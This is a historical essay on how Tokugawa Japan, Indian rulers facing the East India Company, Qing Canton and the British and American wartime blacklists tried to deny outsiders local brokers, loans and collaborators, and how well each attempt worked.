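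IIAS's *A user-centred reinterpretation of the Siebold incident* describes an exchange between the two men. Siebold gave Takahashi an account of a Russian voyage around the world, with maps of Japan and the surrounding region. Takahashi gave him copies of the Japanese survey, although it was illegal to give foreigners maps of Japan. Both men probably knew the risk. After meeting another mapmaker in Edo, Siebold wrote his journal entry in Latin instead of his usual Dutch, apparently so that the interpreters could not read it.

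In the usual account, the explorer Mamiya Rinzo prompted the investigation by telling the government that Siebold had written to him. Van Gulik, Narita and colleagues (1998) published a letter from Siebold to Mamiya that they think could overturn this account. In 1828 the authorities arrested Takahashi, who died in prison. According to Samurai Archives, they also searched Siebold's home several times and jailed many of his friends and students before banishing him in 1829. Siebold had kept copies of the maps and later published them in Europe, so the punishments came too late to protect the secret, though they may have frightened other scholars.

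Takahashi was a senior official, and there is little sign that he wanted to help a foreign power. He wanted information about foreign geography for his work, and the government's restrictions had made it very hard to get. In Becker's terms, the closed border had increased what an outsider could offer, because an official in Edo would trade a state secret for a book that a scholar in London could buy.

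### Did it keep Japan independent?

No European power conquered Japan, but denying outsiders local brokers was probably only a small part of the reason. Japan was heavily armed. A Jesuit who was there put Hideyoshi's army in the Kyushu campaign of 1587 at more than 230,000 men, and Japanese craftsmen made their own muskets and cannon. Japan was also united. After Ieyasu's forces destroyed Hideyori in 1615, no major rival remained for a foreigner to support. Spain was more interested in China, and the Dutch got the trade they wanted.

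Most of that strength and unity came before the strict rules of the 1630s and made them enforceable. Moctezuma did not rule Tlaxcala, so he could hardly have registered its households. There is a stronger case that the rules stopped the missionaries. They had mostly ignored Hideyoshi's 1587 order to leave, but they could no longer sustain a mission once the shogunate combined informers, searches and a closed border.

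These policies did serious harm. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, officials tortured Christians to make them renounce their faith or inform on others. The travel ban exiled Japanese living abroad and ended a prosperous licensed trade with Southeast Asia. Ordinary families had to keep proving that they were not Christians long after the government believed it had eradicated the religion. In the Siebold affair, officials arrested some of the people who knew most about the outside world.

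Vaporis argues that the shogunate did not mean to isolate Japan, since trade with Korea and China grew after the Portuguese left. He also says the restrictions helped Japan enjoy a long peace. But over time people came to see isolation as the ideal, and by the mid-nineteenth century officials were defending it as "ancestral law".

American warships ended the policy. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four ships in 1853, returned with a larger squadron in 1854 and forced the shogunate to sign a treaty. He needed almost no local help, because he could threaten the coast from the sea. The two sides negotiated largely through Dutch, which the shogunate's own interpreters spoke.

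One purpose of the edicts, according to Vaporis, had been to keep hostile daimyo from buying European guns. Once the ports were open, the western domains of Satsuma and Choshu bought modern rifles and ships from foreign merchants, and in 1868 they overthrew the shogunate. Japan remained independent, so the old controls may have protected the Tokugawa dynasty more than the country.

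## India, 1756 to 1800: bankers and lenders who worked with the East India Company

The Tokugawa shoguns could enforce their rules because they had already united Japan, but in India central rule was breaking down in the 1750s. The Mughal emperor in Delhi kept his title, while provincial governors called nawabs ruled largely independently. The East India Company, an English trading corporation, had fortified posts at Calcutta in Bengal and at Madras on the southeast coast. By 1801 it controlled both regions, with considerable help from Indian bankers.

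### What the Company could not supply itself

The Company brought silver to Bengal to buy cloth, but first had to turn it into local coin. From 1718 one banking family, the Jagat Seths, whose title means "banker of the world", controlled the mint at Murshidabad, the provincial capital. According to Banglapedia's *Jagat Sheth Family*, they bought the Europeans' bullion, coined it, received the landholders' taxes and sent the nawab's yearly payment to Delhi. Their hundis, written orders to pay a sum in another city, could be cashed on presentation throughout India. They also lent the Company money.

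Bengal's commerce had a clear chokepoint. *Armenians in Bengal Trade and Politics in the 18th Century* names just three merchant princes who dominated it: the Seths, Umichand and the Armenian Khwaja Wajid.

Bengal's rulers tried to restrict the Company's trade. At one point the governor put so much pressure on cloth merchants that they would not sell to it directly. The Company then arranged for the head of the Seth banking house to buy the cloth and advance the money (Richards 1981, *Mughal State Finance and the Premodern World Economy*). In 1749, after a dispute between the British and some Armenian traders, the nawab Alivardi Khan stopped British boats and cut off provisions to the Company's post at Dhaka. According to The Daily Star's *Plassey*, the Company tried to appease him with a fine Arab horse and eventually paid him off through the Seths. No nawab could easily stop the Seths from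 helping the Company, because his own taxes passed through the same bankers.

The Company also needed soldiers. Robert Clive, its commander in Bengal, had about 3,000 men in 1757, roughly two-thirds of them Indian infantry, or sepoys. The sepoys served for pay, so the Company could use borrowed money to hire troops as well as to buy cloth.

### The plot against Siraj-ud-Daulah

Siraj-ud-Daulah succeeded his grandfather Alivardi in 1756 and captured Calcutta that June. Clive retook it early in 1757, then attacked the nawab's camp and frightened him into a treaty.

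By then the Seths wanted a different nawab. Mahtab Rai, the head of the house, feared that Siraj would seize the family's wealth, according to the National Army Museum. The Company wanted Siraj gone because he was negotiating with the French. The Seths and the Company together offered the throne to Mir Jafar, one of Siraj's generals. Literary Hub's *The Two Mughal Princes Who Stood in the Way* mentions that the Seths had already helped to choose Alivardi as nawab. Banglapedia reports that they also made large "loans" to the Company so that it could risk a war.

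They were also useful inside the court. They told Siraj that the British were only threatening to march on the French settlement at Chandernagore, and he held back the troops that might have saved it. Siraj laughed when the head of the French post near Murshidabad warned him of the plot.

The armies met at Plassey on June 23, 1757. Mir Jafar kept his large force out of the fighting, and the battle was over in a few hours. UCLA's *Battle of Plassey* says the outcome was settled long before the soldiers arrived, and LSE Review of Books (2020) attributes it to betrayal rather than European weapons.

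Historians disagree about who recruited whom. William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy*, in a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Bengalis Recruit the East India Company, 1757* (2020), describes Indian financiers bringing in the Company's private army to remove a ruler who threatened their income. Sushil Chaudhury, writing in The Daily Star, used the Company's own records to argue that the British were the anxious party and kept urging wavering courtiers, right up to the battle, to stick to the plan. According to the Royal Historical Society's *A Historian and his Times*, he also saw no crisis in Bengal for the British to step into. Both accounts can be partly true, since the British could be eager and still need local partners. If Chaudhury is right, though, losing the Seths might have sent the Company looking for other partners instead of ending its plans.

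Siraj could not hold the bankers' loyalty because he could take their money and had no convincing way to promise that he wouldn't. After the February treaty he consulted them and treated them politely, but they thought it was a trick. Bankers elsewhere had learned that a desperate ruler might take their money by force. *Introduction* (Sheth 2023), the opening chapter of a study of the Jhaveri banking family, describes a case from 1726 in Gujarat, in western India. Khushalchand Jhaveri had already lent the Mughal governor several hundred thousand rupees and hesitated to lend more. The governor whipped him in front of the city's elite, had men dig up his house for treasure, whipped him again and took another 200,000 rupees. Khushalchand's sons later became bankers to the Gaekwads, a dynasty that replaced Mughal rule in much of Gujarat, and guaranteed financial deals that British officials arranged.

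At first the Seths profited from Plassey. Mir Jafar depended on them completely, and Clive promised them the French company's property to cover what the French owed them. They also kept the Company's banking business for some years. Banglapedia's *Jagat Sheth* dates the end of this business to 1773, when the treasury moved from Murshidabad to Calcutta.

### Mir Qasim kills the bankers

In 1760 the Company replaced Mir Jafar with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who proved much less pliable. Menon's *The Carnatic Debts and the Agrarian Crisis of the Eighteenth Century* quotes the Indian historian R. C. Dutt, who describes how Mir Qasim moved his capital away from British influence, paid off everything he owed the British within two years, and fought to keep Bengal's inland trade for his own subjects.

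He also expelled the Seths from his court. In 1763, as relations with the Company collapsed into war, he detained Mahtab Rai and his cousin Swarup Chand, and later that year he had them killed.

It changed very little. The Company won the war, and in 1765 the emperor granted it the diwani, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. With that income, it no longer needed to borrow from the people who used to handle the taxes. The surviving Seths kept serving the Company, and Banglapedia attributes the family's decline mostly to the Company's new position and to the European firms that took over large-scale banking in the 1780s and 1790s.

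If Siraj had arrested the same two men in April 1757, he might have broken up the conspiracy. But he would also have jailed the managers of his own mint and tax receipts, and given every other banker in Bengal a reason to hope for a British victory. Mir Qasim also risked alienating the other bankers, but for much less benefit, because the brokers he killed had already given the Company what it needed from them.

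### Tipu Sultan closes his ports

Mysore, in the south, was better placed to refuse the Company. Menon calls Mysore the one exception to the region's disorder, under Haidar Ali and then his son Tipu Sultan, who revived its economy for a time. In 1785 Tipu banned the export of pepper, sandalwood and cardamom through his ports and forbade local merchants to trade with the Company. He set up state trading houses to sell the goods instead.

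Tipu ruled the ports and the merchants, so he could enforce his embargo on the British far better than Moctezuma could enforce his ban on dealing with Cortés. But the embargo withheld only merchandise. The loss of Mysore's pepper hurt British traders on the west coast and gave them a reason to want the pepper country for themselves. It did not reduce the taxes and loans from other regions that paid for the Company's army.

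The Company went to war with Tipu in 1790, after he attacked Travancore, a British ally. The Marathas and the Nizam of Hyderabad fought on the Company's side. Tipu lost about half his territory in the peace of 1792, including most of the pepper-growing Malabar coast, and he died fighting the British in 1799. Menon attributes his defeat to disunity among the Indian powers and the expense of constant war. The trade ban probably made some British purchases more expensive for a few years. It may also have helped bring about the war, though the attack on Travancore would have been enough to cause it.

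### The Arcot debts

At Madras, by contrast, the outsiders lent to a local ruler. Muhammad Ali, the nawab of Arcot, ruled the Carnatic, the country along the southeast coast, with British backing. The Company charged him for the troops that protected him. From about 1760 he paid these charges by borrowing privately from the Company's employees, at first at 36% a year and later at 25% and 20%. As security he let them collect the taxes of whole districts.

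In 1767 the lenders consolidated these debts at £880,000. Menon doubts that the nawab ever received even £100,000 of this in cash. When the Company ordered the interest cut to 10%, the nawab was so afraid of losing his creditors that he rolled the old principal and arrears into a new fund, added 20%, and paid 10% on the larger amount, which came to £88,000 a year. The creditors also obtained the revenue of fifteen districts, worth £320,000 a year.

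The "Cavalry Loan" of 1777 began when the nawab needed £160,000 to pay off mutinous horsemen. Three Company servants promised to provide it within four months, but two years later they still had not paid. The nawab had meanwhile signed over several districts to them, so any money they eventually gave his soldiers came from his own taxes. They still charged him 12% interest a year. Seven years' simple interest at that rate would bring the debt to £294,400, and in 1784 the British government recognized a debt of £294,000, which would continue to accrue interest at 12%.

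The largest loan, also consolidated in 1777, stood at about £2.4 million at 12%. It broke the express orders of the Company's directors in London, who in 1769 had dissolved the governing council at Madras and ordered their employees to have no more financial dealings with the nawab. This credit restriction came from the outsider's own head office. It failed because the officials who should have enforced it were making money from the loans, so the chance of punishment, in Becker's terms, was close to zero. Thomas Rumbold, governor of Madras in 1778, was one of the nawab's creditors.

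The debts led the Company into wars. The directors suspected that creditors had encouraged the nawab to fight Mysore in the 1760s so that he could repay them from Mysore's taxes. In 1773 the British helped him seize the rich kingdom of Thanjavur, and he assigned its revenue to a group of creditors led by Paul Benfield. According to the statesman Edmund Burke, Benfield used some of his fortune to get eight members of Parliament elected, including himself.

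Parliament ordered an inquiry in 1784, but the government then treated the creditors generously, setting aside £480,000 a year from the Carnatic to repay them. It assumed that the province yielded £1.2 million, but the real figure was nearer £800,000. To make the payments, the nawab borrowed from Benfield at 24%, which added another £118,000 a year in interest.

The creditors of the nawab of the Carnatic gained control of his government district by district. Before lending, a creditor would insist on choosing both the tax manager and the military commander of the district he was to receive. The managers borrowed from Indian and foreign moneylenders, who took the crop as security and had cultivators who paid late starved and beaten. Many people fled. When the nawab's son died in 1801, the Company annexed the Carnatic. Its commissioners then found claims of around £30 million, most of them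 based on forged bonds.

*Empire of Impartiality* (Zhang 2024) summarizes the historian Jessica Hanser's argument that the nawab lost his independence through loans that began voluntarily. Hanser argues that the Chinese port of Canton, which had a debt crisis in the same years, avoided the same fate because it had firmer officials and tighter control of foreigners.

The broker at Madras was the nawab, Muhammad Ali. The lenders needed his legal right to tax, and nobody above him could stop him from selling it. He could have refused to borrow, as Mir Qasim more or less did in Bengal, but a ruler looking after himself had good reason to accept the loans. Dutt pointed out that Mir Qasim lost his throne and died in exile, while Muhammad Ali lived in luxury and died old.

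### Did bankers bring down the Mughals?

Leonard's *The ‘Great Firm’ Theory of the Decline of the Mughal Empire* (1979) proposes that Indian bankers had earlier helped to ruin the Mughal Empire by withdrawing their credit. In her view, the large banking houses were indispensable allies of the Mughal state. Between 1650 and 1750, she argues, they moved their credit and trade to regional rulers and the European companies, and the empire went bankrupt.

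Richards accepted much of what she wrote about the eighteenth century but rejected the rest. He argued that the empire at its height financed itself. The emperor Akbar left seventy million rupees in cash when he died in 1605, and armed escorts carried most official funds around the country. Even rebels didn't need bankers. During a coup in 1712, the governor of Bihar seized a tax shipment from Bengal worth over ten million rupees, far more than the few hundred thousand the rebels took from the traders of Patna.

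Leonard (1981), in *Indigenous Banking Firms in Mughal India*, replied that an empire can have a full treasury and still need short-term credit. One Mughal army waited five months for its pay, and there is no record of serious distress. Richards took this as a sign that the army did not need bankers, while Leonard took it as a sign that local lenders had fed the troops. She also cited the historian Irfan Habib's estimate that officials sent about as much money by hundi as merchants did. This shows that the state used bankers heavily, but not that they could have destroyed it by refusing their services.

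Neither of them had found a banking family that served the Mughals and then the states that replaced them. Sheth follows one such family, the Jhaveris, through both periods, using royal orders, chronicles and accounts by Jain monks. He mostly agrees with Richards about the seventeenth century, finding that the Mughals turned to the Jhaveris in emergencies such as wars of succession but did not depend on them for ordinary business. From the 1680s, long campaigns in the south drained the treasury. Governors then began to borrow and extort money, and bankers became essential to the governors and later to the rulers who replaced them. On this evidence, the bankers' departure was more a result of the empire's decline than a cause of it, though it probably made recovery harder.

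### Could the bankers have stopped the Company?

Like the new regional rulers, the Company had soldiers to pay and no secure tax base before 1765. After that it had land revenue, as the Mughals once had, and a refusal by bankers in Bengal would have mattered much less. Refusing could have made a large difference for perhaps nine years, from the fall of Calcutta in 1756 to the grant of the diwani in 1765.

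Even in those years the Company could meet some of its needs without Indian bankers. It had retaken Calcutta with ships and with troops from Madras before the Seths joined the plot. It could reward Mir Jafar with a throne without borrowing money. British employees could also lend, and the Arcot creditors lent the Company money at 8% during a war with Haidar Ali, though much of that money had presumably been squeezed from the Carnatic. World History Encyclopedia's *The Anarchy*, a review of Dalrymple's book, lists easy credit among several causes of the Company's success, along with quarrels between Indian states and Mir Jafar's treachery.

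A united refusal would also have been hard to arrange, because nobody represented bankers across the whole subcontinent, though the Seths might have spoken for much of Bengal. *Banias and the British* (Subramanian 2008) examines the role of Indian credit in British expansion in western India. Officials there wanted to curb the bankers' power by the early nineteenth century, so the British evidently still depended on lenders there.

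The bankers could probably have delayed the Company by refusing it credit. Without the Seths' money and influence at court, the coup of 1757 might well have failed or never started, and the Company might have remained a troublesome trading firm in Bengal for years longer. To stop the Company permanently, the bankers would have had to keep refusing through repeated succession disputes, even though the ruler they were protecting might rob them.

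## Canton, 1757 to 1842: bans on foreign loans, servants and language teachers

The East India Company faced a much stronger government in China than in Bengal. The Qing dynasty, founded by Manchus from the northeast, ruled the whole country and welcomed foreign trade on its own terms. In December 1757 the Qianlong emperor closed the port of Ningbo to Europeans, which left the British with Canton (now Guangzhou), in the far south. Within three years his officials had written rules to cut foreign traders off from almost every kind of local help. Japan had confined the Dutch similarly, but Canton's trade was far larger, and the money involved gave people more reason to break the rules.

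### The Flint affair

The Company wanted to trade farther north, where duties were lower and goods cost less to bring to port. It also had complaints about Canton, including the debts of a merchant who had died insolvent. But foreigners were not allowed to write to the emperor, and their petitions went through the local officials and merchants they were complaining about.

James Flint, a Company employee, could get around this because he knew Chinese. A ship's captain had left him in China as a boy to learn the language, and according to Engelsberg Ideas' *James Flint* he was the first Briton on record to do so. *The Chinese cornerstone of modern banking* (Grant, 2012) describes how Flint sailed north in 1759 with a petition in formal Chinese. Officials turned him away at Ningbo, so he went on to Tianjin, about seventy miles from Beijing, and submitted the petition there. The emperor sent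 investigators to Canton, and they removed the customs commissioner, whom Europeans called the "Hoppo", for corruption.

The authorities also looked for whoever had written the petition, and settled on Liu Yabian, a small trader from Sichuan who owed the Company money. They executed him in public on December 6, 1759. They sentenced Flint to three years in prison in Macao, the Portuguese settlement near Canton, and then banished him for life.

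The historian Huiling Yang, quoted in Language Log's *Death to Chinese language teachers*, writes that the court also blamed Liu for teaching Flint Chinese for money. Teaching may not have been a crime in itself, since another historian quoted there knew of no Qing law against it, and Catholic missionaries in Beijing had to learn the language. But the missionaries usually had to promise to stay in China for life, while Flint worked for a foreign company and had used his Chinese to bypass the officials at Canton. Several of the historians think the court was concerned about state security.

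### The five regulations of 1760

Li Shiyao, the governor-general at Canton, proposed five rules, and the emperor approved them in January 1760.

- Foreigners had to leave Canton when the trading season ended. Anyone with unfinished business could wait in Macao.
- While in Canton, they had to live in buildings run by licensed merchants, who were to watch them.
- Chinese could not borrow from foreigners, and only approved interpreters and purchasing agents, called compradors, could work for them.
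- Foreigners could not hire people to carry letters inland or to find out prices there.
- More soldiers would guard the anchorage at Whampoa, where one officer and twelve men had been keeping order among crews of 100 to 200 per ship.

The loan rule had a different purpose from the credit controls described so far. The British at Canton were not short of money, and Li worried that Chinese merchants in debt to them became "very toadying and obsequious". In one of the two translations that Grant reprints, the loan rule itself names Liu Yabian as an example of the trouble foreign money caused. Liu may have agreed to help Flint because he owed the Company money.

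Most of the threatened punishments were for Chinese borrowers, servants, letter carriers and local magistrates who ignored violations. The rules seldom specified a penalty for the foreigner. Grant thinks the bans on learning Chinese and on collecting inland prices were fairly easy to evade. When the missionary Robert Morrison arrived in 1807, he found that helping a foreigner learn Chinese was still forbidden, supposedly on pain of death. He learned it anyway and published a large Chinese-English dictionary between 1815 and 1823.

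### Merchants who answered for the foreigners

The government relied on the licensed merchants, known as hong merchants after their firms, to enforce the rules. From about 1735 every foreign ship needed one of them as its security merchant. He guaranteed its customs duties, and officials could fine or jail him for what the foreigners did. In return he got a privileged share of the ship's business. After 1760 only about ten firms could deal in the main goods, such as tea. Compradors also passed what they heard from cooks, porters and guards to the interpreters, who told the officials.

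The government could watch ten rich merchants with families in Canton more easily than every shopkeeper in the city, and it could ruin any of the ten who disobeyed. But these merchants were also the foreigners' main brokers. They sold the foreigners tea, housed them, passed on their petitions and lived off the profits of foreign trade. A license usually cost $30,000 to $80,000 in Spanish silver dollars. Leaving the trade could cost more, and one merchant is said to have paid $500,000 in 1807 for permission to retire, which officials later revoked.

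The officials who supervised the merchants made money from the trade too. Of the 36 merchants licensed between 1760 and 1843, 29 got their licenses under just six Hoppos, and many of the Hoppos who sold the most licenses had arrived in Canton owing money to the imperial household. The Company learned to take advantage of the officials' interest in money. In 1760 the merchants had formed a guild, the Cohong, that set uniform prices. In 1771 the Company gave the guild's leader, Puankhequa, 100,000 taels of silver (about $139,000) to persuade the governor-general, Li Shiyao, who had proposed the rules of 1760, to dissolve it. The historian Earl Pritchard considered the deal a disaster for the Company as well, because officials could now demand money from the merchants one at a time, and several merchants soon failed.

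### Why the loan ban failed

The merchants were always short of cash. According to Zhang, a typical merchant started with capital worth less than a fifth of his yearly business, and he had to pay duties and advances to tea suppliers in silver. Britons who had made fortunes in India were looking for somewhere to invest them, and they lent to the merchants at 18 to 20% a year, and sometimes up to 40%.

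By law, a borrower could be banished to Xinjiang, in the far northwest, and a lender could lose the money, but officials never confiscated a foreigner's loan. Grant explains that officials at Canton owed Beijing a fixed sum in customs revenue and had to make up any shortfall themselves. If an official confiscated a loan and the foreigners stopped trading in protest, he could be ruined and unemployed workers might riot, so it was safer to leave the problem to his successor.

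The ban did stop merchants from mortgaging their property to foreign lenders, as some had done before 1760. Presumably the local magistrate would no longer accept the documents. Lenders needed a public office to record a mortgage, but they could still lend silver in private.

The authorities tolerated the loans and even helped to collect them. From 1772 the Company pursued a merchant called Wayqua for a debt of about $16,000. The governor had Wayqua beaten, the normal punishment for a bad debt. In January 1777 the emperor decided that this was far too lenient and approved a charge of "collaborating with foreigners and cheating them out of their money", an offense that the legal code listed under the interrogation of spies. Wayqua died in prison that June. His relatives paid half the debt. The emperor's officials had to pay the rest out of their salaries, then recovered the money from the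 other merchants. Other lenders noticed that a law meant to keep Chinese from conspiring with foreigners was now helping foreigners to collect illegal debts.

### The frigate and the settlement of 1780

By 1779 foreign creditors were claiming over $5 million, about $4.3 million of it British, according to *The Wings of a Butterfly* (Grant, 2014). Company staff looked into the British claims and found that the merchants had received only about $1.1 million in cash and goods, and that the rest was interest.

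The creditors in Madras offered the commander of the British fleet in India 10% of whatever he recovered for them. He sent a frigate, the *Sea Horse*, under Captain John Panton, who reached Canton in September 1779. The Company's own staff begged Panton not to go ahead, because they expected bankruptcies and disrupted trade, and the merchants offered him $40,000 to withhold his letter. He delivered it anyway. The governor told him that the loans had broken the ban of 1760, but promised to inform the emperor. The creditors and the European companies' agents said they had never heard of the ban, although the Company had translated it within weeks of its announcement.

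The emperor ruled in July 1780. The settlement rejected every claim against Coqua, a bankrupt merchant from whom the British claimed about $1.15 million, because his creditors had not come forward when his case was first heard. It also cut other claims under a Chinese law that barred lenders from recovering more in interest than they had lent. The merchants Yngshaw and Kewshaw were to be banished, and the surviving firms had to repay about $833,000 of their British debts in ten yearly installments without interest. The French and other creditors got nothing. Pritchard estimated that the British recovered at most $1.2 million in all, a little more than they had lent.

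The surviving merchants did not want to pay for their rivals' mistakes. Grant describes how the Hoppo made them wait at his office from morning to night, day after day, without seeing them, while his deputy threatened to put chains around their necks. Eventually they agreed to guarantee the foreign debts of any licensed merchant who failed in the future. A new tax on foreign trade would help cover the cost.

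This made lending to the merchants very safe. Suppose a foreigner lent $100 at 20% compound interest. After four years the debt would be $207, slightly over the legal maximum of $200. If the borrower then went bankrupt and the guild repaid $200 in ten yearly installments, starting a year later, the lender would still have earned nearly 8% a year, more than British government bonds paid. Zhang calls the loans a secured, high-yield investment. The merchants kept borrowing even though officials repeated the ban many times.

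### Why Canton did not become another Madras

Hanser, the historian who compared Canton with Madras, thinks Canton escaped the nawab of Arcot's fate because Qing officials could settle at least some of the claims and kept foreign traders under control. The settlement does seem to have helped, since Panton achieved nothing more when he returned in 1780, and the Company afterward refused to help the creditors further.

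The officials had less control over the foreigners. In October 1779 Abraham Leslie, a junior Company surgeon who had lent his savings to a bankrupt merchant, seized the man's premises with loaded pistols, several Indian sailors and some large dogs. He later took over a second building and advertised rooms to let. Officials put a Chinese carpenter in irons for helping Leslie with his signs, but they could not remove Leslie himself. They paid him $17,500 to leave, but he stayed. It took them about two years to arrest and deport him.

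The security available to lenders may have mattered more. At Madras they obtained the taxes of whole districts, while at Canton, once mortgages stopped, they held only promises from private merchants, who had no taxes to pledge. The Hoppo usually served for a year and answered to Beijing, so he could not have pledged the province's revenue. The Company also had an army at Madras and none at Canton. With only two cases, it is hard to know how much each difference contributed.

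The emperor had taken the same line with Wayqua before any warship came, so his generosity was probably not a concession to the warship. He also took it with Sulu, a small sultanate in what is now the southern Philippines, which could not have threatened China. In 1780 a Chinese trader called Wang Sanyang sold pearls and edible birds' nests for the sultan of Sulu and squandered the proceeds. The provincial governor proposed exile, but the emperor had Wang strangled on the wharf at Amoy in front of other merchants.

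Zhang attributes such decisions to the kind of empire the Manchus ruled. The emperor governed many peoples and based his authority partly on treating "inner" and "outer" ones alike. He distrusted the Han Chinese majority in its dealings with outsiders, and he thought earlier dynasties had fallen partly because they mistreated foreigners. He therefore saw the lenders at Canton as lone travelers cheated by cunning merchants, although the lenders were rich and the merchants desperate for cash. Grant puts more weight on internal order, arguing that the court wanted to stop debtors from becoming so beholden to foreigners that they served foreign interests. The two explanations are compatible, since paying off a merchant's debts compensated the foreigners and also freed him from them, though it encouraged them to lend to the next merchant.

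### Neglect and the opium trade

In 1794 the court replaced the ban on foreign debt with a limit of 100,000 taels. Many merchants exceeded the limit and were not punished for that alone, but between 1777 and 1828 the authorities ordered the banishment of eleven who could not pay their debts. Some of the exiles became bookkeepers in government boatyards. By 1815 senior officials were reporting that only three or four of the guild's ten merchants were really well off, and that the indebted ones "are controlled by the barbarian merchants". Most of the men who were supposed to supervise the foreigners now depended on them for money. Grant shows that nobody new joined the guild between 1815 and 1828, because a license had come to seem more of a burden than a benefit.

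In 1831 the governor and his colleagues admitted to the emperor that the rules of 1760 had "gradually been neglected", and proposed to relax several of them in a memorial that Grant reprints. Foreigners would be allowed to stay until they had sold their goods, because up to 100 ships now came to Canton, compared with 30 or 40 in Qianlong's time. They could have Chinese porters and watchmen if a comprador hired the men and reported their names. Borrowing would remain illegal, but foreigners were to report each year what the merchants owed them, and the government promised that if a merchant failed, any reported debt would be repaid in installments.

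The ban on opium also failed. China had outlawed the drug in 1729 and again in 1799, but foreigners brought it to Canton and bribed officials to ignore it. After a crackdown in 1821, they moved the trade to ships moored off Lintin Island, outside the mouth of the river, where Chinese smugglers came to buy. The licensed merchants mostly stayed out of it because they were too exposed, but the foreigners did not need them because they could use any boatman willing to take the risk. Imports grew from about 5,000 chests a year around 1820 to more than 30,000 by the late 1830s.

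Grant thinks the loan ban was partly to blame for opium smuggling, because foreigners learned from it that Chinese prohibitions meant little. The ban probably played a small part, since opium profits were large enough to attract smugglers anyway, and a Company employee remarked in 1835 that no official at Canton had clean hands.

### The hunt for traitors

In March 1839 Lin Zexu, a commissioner sent from Beijing to end the opium trade, surrounded the foreign quarter with guards and ordered all the Chinese servants and compradors to leave. About 350 foreigners spent some six weeks cooking and cleaning for themselves, and the British surrendered more than 20,000 chests of opium. Lin could do this because the old restrictions had gathered the foreigners in one small riverside district, with a limited number of known staff.

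That summer he also cut off food and servants to the British at Macao, and they moved to ships off Hong Kong. In September British vessels fired on Chinese war junks that were stopping villagers from selling provisions to the British. These were among the first shots of the Opium War. Britain sent a fleet in 1840.

The British fleet hired pilots and laborers and bought food and information from people along the coast. Qing officials blamed many of their defeats on *hanjian*, or Han Chinese traitors. At Zhenjiang, on the Yangzi River, the Manchu commander Hailing shut the city gates in July 1842 and had townspeople killed as suspected traitors before the British attacked. The city fell on July 21. The killings are unlikely to have deprived the British of anyone they relied on, and they gave residents reason to fear their own garrison. Steamships and heavy guns contributed more to the British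 victory than local helpers did, as they later would to Perry's success in Japan.

The Treaty of Nanjing, signed that August, dismantled most of what remained of the system. It ended the licensed merchants' monopoly and opened five ports, including Ningbo, the port the Company had wanted in the 1750s. It required the emperor to pardon all Chinese who had served or dealt with the British, and to free those in prison for it. China also had to pay $3 million to cover the merchants' outstanding debts. According to the book version of Grant's *The Chinese Cornerstone of Modern Banking*, it paid in full on July 23, 1843.

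### What the rules delayed

From 1757 until the First Opium War, British trade with China stayed in one port, Canton. Over the same period, the East India Company went from holding a few trading posts in India to ruling most of the country. In China it collected no taxes and had no local prince to install as ruler.

The rules helped, but British priorities probably mattered more. The Company made good profits from Chinese tea and did not want a war to interrupt the trade, as its staff showed when they tried to stop Panton. Many private traders were also content with Canton. The American merchant Robert Bennet Forbes wrote in 1831 that he preferred it to the forms and permits of London. The Qing government was also strong enough in the eighteenth century to make an invasion look foolish. By 1839 the Company had lost its monopoly, opium provided a large share of British India's revenue, and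 Britain had steamships that could fight their way up Chinese rivers. The rules could not protect China once Britain decided to use force.

The most successful measures were those that a few officials could carry out without losing money, such as refusing to register a mortgage. To enforce the ban on loans, officials had to risk their own fortunes, and the ban may have done more harm than good. When the merchant Hingtae failed in the 1830s with foreign debts of more than $2 million, his creditors expected the guild to pay. The guild offered installments over nine years or more. In 1838 British merchants appealed to their government to step in, as the Madras lenders had appealed to the navy in 1779, and this time the government made repayment of the debts one of its demands in the war.

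## Blacklists and the punishment of collaborators, 1914 to 2021

The Qing court had tried to control whom foreigners could hire and borrow from in one Chinese port. During the First World War, Britain tried to keep merchants all over the world from serving Germany, including those it did not govern. The Royal Navy had stopped most of Germany's own shipping, but German traders in neutral countries such as Argentina still had warehouses, local partners and bank accounts. Britain could not fine a merchant in Buenos Aires for helping these traders, but it could forbid British firms to do business with him.

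### Britain's Statutory List

Parliament passed the law authorizing the blacklist in December 1915, and the government named the first firms in February 1916. According to Hansard (1916), the record of debates in Parliament, the Foreign Trade Department of the Foreign Office compiled the names, and the Privy Council Office issued them as a legal order. The government could list people for their associations as well as their nationality, so it could list a Chilean who worked closely with Germans. The proclamation, which the US State Department's Office of the Historian reprints, extended the existing ban on trading with the enemy to everyone on the list, so British exporters could not trade with a listed firm in Chile, much as they could not trade with a firm in Germany.

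A British official privately told the American ambassador that the aim of the blacklists was "to smash German commerce wherever found", according to a cable published by the Office of the Historian. By June 1916 the lists covered 18 countries and colonies, from Norway to Peru. By mid-August they had 443 names in South America alone, most of them German.

Listing a firm also hurt the British companies that dealt with it. One member of Parliament wanted to see the names in advance, so that the government could drop any whose listing would harm Britain more than Germany. In the Gazette (1916), the government's official newspaper, the Foreign Trade Department offered to ask British representatives abroad for substitutes for a company's listed partners, with the applicant paying for any telegrams. A company that faced a lawsuit in a neutral country for breaking off a deal could apply for a license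 to complete the deal. These measures reduced what companies lost by obeying the ban. At Canton, by contrast, the ban on foreign loans had left the merchants as short of silver as before.

Lord Robert Cecil, the minister responsible for the policy, told Parliament in August 1916 that it was gradually achieving its aims. He was defending his own department, and the exchange in Hansard contains no trade figures. The list probably made business harder for German merchants overseas, but it is hard to say by how much because the naval blockade was also hurting German trade.

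### The American lists

The United States passed its Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917, six months after it entered the war. The act banned unlicensed business with, or on behalf of, anyone the trader knew or had reasonable cause to believe was an enemy. In July 1941, while the country was still officially neutral, President Roosevelt used the amended act to create a blacklist for Latin America, the Proclaimed List of Certain Blocked Nationals.

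The State Department prepared the Proclaimed List with the Treasury, the Justice and Commerce departments and two other agencies. It began with about 1,800 firms and people whom the government accused of aiding Germany or Italy. Once a firm was listed, its property came under the American freezing order and exports to it were restricted. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Authorizing a Proclaimed List of Certain Blocked Nationals and Controlling Certain Exports* (1941) passed the rules on to every bank in its district.

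A listed firm could try to trade through an unlisted relative or partner, so Roosevelt's *Proclamation 2497* warned that absence from the list did not clear a person or firm. Each entry covered all of a firm's branches in the country. Later editions of the list also told users to check every surname in a Spanish name, since a clerk who checked only one might miss the entry.

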